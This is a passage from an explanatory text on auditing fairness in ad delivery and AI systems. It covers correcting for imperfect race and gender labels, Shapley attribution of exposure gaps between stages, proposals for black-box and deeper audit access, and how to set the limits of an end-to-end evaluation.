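The solution is b = 8.7% and w = 11.3%. Imana and colleagues use this kind of correction to estimate how many people of each race saw an ad, then retest the difference. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected audit missed skews as large as a ratio of about 0.59, while the corrected audit detected them. Larger audiences also helped, as did stricter labelling, which excludes people whose names are not strongly associated with one race.

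The correction assumes that ad delivery responds to people's true race and that the auditor knows the error rates exactly, which won't be true in a new city. It also magnifies chance variation. In the example, it multiplies both the measured gap and the random error by nearly three, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as observed data. The test will therefore probably raise more false alarms than its stated 5%. Meta uses a similar estimate of race to check its housing ads, and Imana and colleagues could not tell whether the company allows for errors in the estimate.

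A different problem arises when a platform gives some people no label at all. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group separately. When Corpus and Koenecke tried to correct the male skew in the state agency's ads for people starting businesses, they compared three kinds of targeting. The original campaigns targeted everyone. For six weeks, the researchers then ran campaigns aimed at one gender alone, alongside campaigns aimed at the other gender plus the unknown users. The table shows men's share of impressions among users with a known label, with 99% confidence intervals:

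| Campaign goal | Everyone | One gender plus unknown | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) |
| Conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |

The researchers recommend including unknown users as a compromise between skew and cost, since narrower targeting made impressions more expensive. The evidence that this reduces skew in who sees the ads is weak. The change in the clicks campaign was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, although spending on men and women became more equal. Targeting one gender at a time moved the clicks campaign closer to parity but showed the ad to nobody in the unknown group, whose members are more likely to be poor or non-binary, according to research the paper cites. An auditor who left unknown users out of the calculation would have recorded an improvement even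 though the ad had excluded them completely.

Corpus and Koenecke tested how much the missing labels mattered by randomly assigning genders to the unknown users under several assumptions and recalculating the skew 1,000 times for each. The result changed little if unknown users resembled the known ones or were evenly split, but the male skew grew if they were mostly men.

Any evaluator can calculate how much users of unknown gender could change the result. If an ad gets 440 impressions from men, 360 from women and 200 from unknown users, men account for 55% of the known impressions. Their true share of all impressions is between 44%, if all the unknown users are women, and 64%, if they are all men. The evaluator should report that range along with the best estimate. If the range is too wide to be useful, asking a random sample of the unknown users for their gender would narrow it much more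 than a cleverer calculation.

### Tracing a gap by switching stages on and off

When stages only filter people, the stage ratios show how much each stage contributes to the final ratio. Assigning responsibility is harder when stages interact. Suppose a platform introduces a new click predictor and a new retrieval step. The gap in exposure between men and women is 0 percentage points with neither change, 1 point with either change alone, and 6 points with both.

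To find out which change is responsible, an engineer might switch them off one after the other. But the answer depends on the order:

| Switched off first | Points attributed to the predictor | Points attributed to retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 5 (gap falls from 6 to 1) | 1 (gap falls from 1 to 0) |
| Retrieval | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Averaging over all possible orders gives the **Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation. Its shares always add up to the whole gap, which simpler methods don't guarantee. Testing each change alone and adding the effects would account for only 2 of the 6 points. Removing each one separately from the full system and adding the effects would give a total of 10.

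The average divides responsibility fairly, but it is a poor guide to repairs. Here, switching off either change would reduce the gap by 5 points, not 3, so the platform could drop whichever is less valuable. Suppose instead that either change alone produced the full 6-point gap, and that both together also produced 6. Each change's Shapley value would still be 3, but removing only one would not reduce the gap. The evaluator should therefore publish the gap for every combination along with the average.

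Testing every combination of changes can take many tests. Two changes have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, so an evaluator would have to test a sample of them or group related changes together. Detecting small effects also takes large tests. With exposure rates near 50%, detecting the 6-point gap takes about 1,600 people in each group, but a 1-point gap takes about 58,000. So two teams that each tested their own change on a few thousand users would probably both report that it was harmless.

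Some stages can't simply be removed. An ad auction needs some prediction of clicks, so an engineer testing the click predictor has to replace it with an older one or one that gives everyone the same score. The test then measures the predictor's effect relative to that replacement. Outsiders can vary only what the platform lets them control, such as an ad's picture, budget or objective, as in paired-ad experiments.

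### What auditors should examine, and how much they need to see

Several research groups have called for broader evaluations, but they mean different things by "broader." Black and colleagues focus on the "pipeline" of choices involved in building a model, from deciding what it should predict to collecting data, training it and monitoring its use. They surveyed fairness research and found that it had concentrated on the training step and neglected the choice of problem and what happens after release. They also found that people need better tools to trace harms to their causes. In a class of 37 graduate students who had all studied machine learning, many could not connect a harm to a plausible cause. One group said a child welfare tool produced racial disparities because it had only three racial categories, but did not explain how that could cause them.

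*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader evaluation with three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For false information, an evaluator would measure how often the system makes factual errors, whether people believe them, and then whether public trust in the media declines. The researchers surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most belonged to the first layer. Their argument comes from safety engineering, where checking each part separately worked for simple industrial processes but fails when software and people interact freely.

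*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include at least **black-box access**, meaning that the auditor can give the system inputs and observe its outputs. This provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, whatever is inside it, but only if the auditor's inputs go through the same software as everyone else's. Direct tests of the model behind Claude Code did not meet this condition.

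*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't study a system's parts separately. For example, they can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter applied afterwards. The paper calls for giving auditors access to the model's internal workings and to documents, data and details of how the company uses the model. When a system has several stages, outside tests are the best evidence of what people experience, but auditors usually need inside access to find out why.

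Companies object that such access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests on the company's own servers without copying the model, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. They also describe a system in which auditors develop a test on a mock version of the model and data, and the company then runs it on the real ones. These safeguards would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, and some of them rely on technology that is still being developed.

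For ad platforms, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose a narrower form of access, which they call platform-supported auditing. It has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad and separate lists of users from each group.
2. The platform calculates how relevant it considers the ad to each user.
3. It adds noise to protect privacy and returns the distribution of scores for each group.
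4. The auditor checks whether the scores treat the groups fairly.

The auditor never sees the code or any individual's score. Because of the noise, an audit using the fairness measure analysed needs about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many. That would be a modest increase for evidence that paired ads can't provide. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but it doesn't specify a technical method, and a platform would still need to build this one.

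These proposals would differ in how well they explained why fewer women saw the warehouse job:

| Proposal | Would it find the cause? |
|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Only if the platform examined its own delivery models. Examining the screening program would not help |
| Weidinger and colleagues | It could reveal unequal effects on men and women, but would need other methods to trace them to a stage |
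| Casper and colleagues | Yes, if access covered the auction and its records |
| Platform-supported auditing | Yes, if the platform predicted less interest from women. No, if other advertisers outbid the employer |

Platform-supported auditing deliberately excludes competition between advertisers to isolate the platform's own predictions, so it is a component audit of an upstream stage. It would be valuable, but an end-to-end evaluation would also need to count who saw the ad.

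### Where to stop

One objection to end-to-end evaluation is that a path has no natural start or end, so an evaluation that tried to cover all of it would never finish. For example, fewer women may qualify for warehouse jobs because of their schooling or earlier employers, and being hired affects a person's later career.

A workable rule is to start the evaluation where an organisation in the path first chooses who can receive the opportunity, end it at the outcome named in the first requirement, and include every stage in between that can change who gets the opportunity. For the warehouse job, the evaluation starts with qualified adults in the area, before the employer's targeting, and ends at the hire. It leaves out schooling because neither the employer nor the platform controls it. For an AI assistant, the path starts when a person's request enters the company's software and ends with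 the answer or action. If the company claims that its assistant doesn't harm people, the evaluation also has to cover what people do with the answers.

The evaluator should name whatever lies outside these limits and calculate how much it could change the result. If the measured path has a ratio of 0.95, an earlier stage with a ratio of about 0.84 would bring the overall ratio down to 0.80. If a gap of that size is plausible, the evaluator should measure the earlier stage or make a narrower claim.

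The same applies when a company refuses to share its records. An outside experiment may be able to measure across the missing stage, as paired ads do for the auction. If that isn't possible, an employer can claim equal chances of being hired only for the men and women who applied, not for men and women in general.
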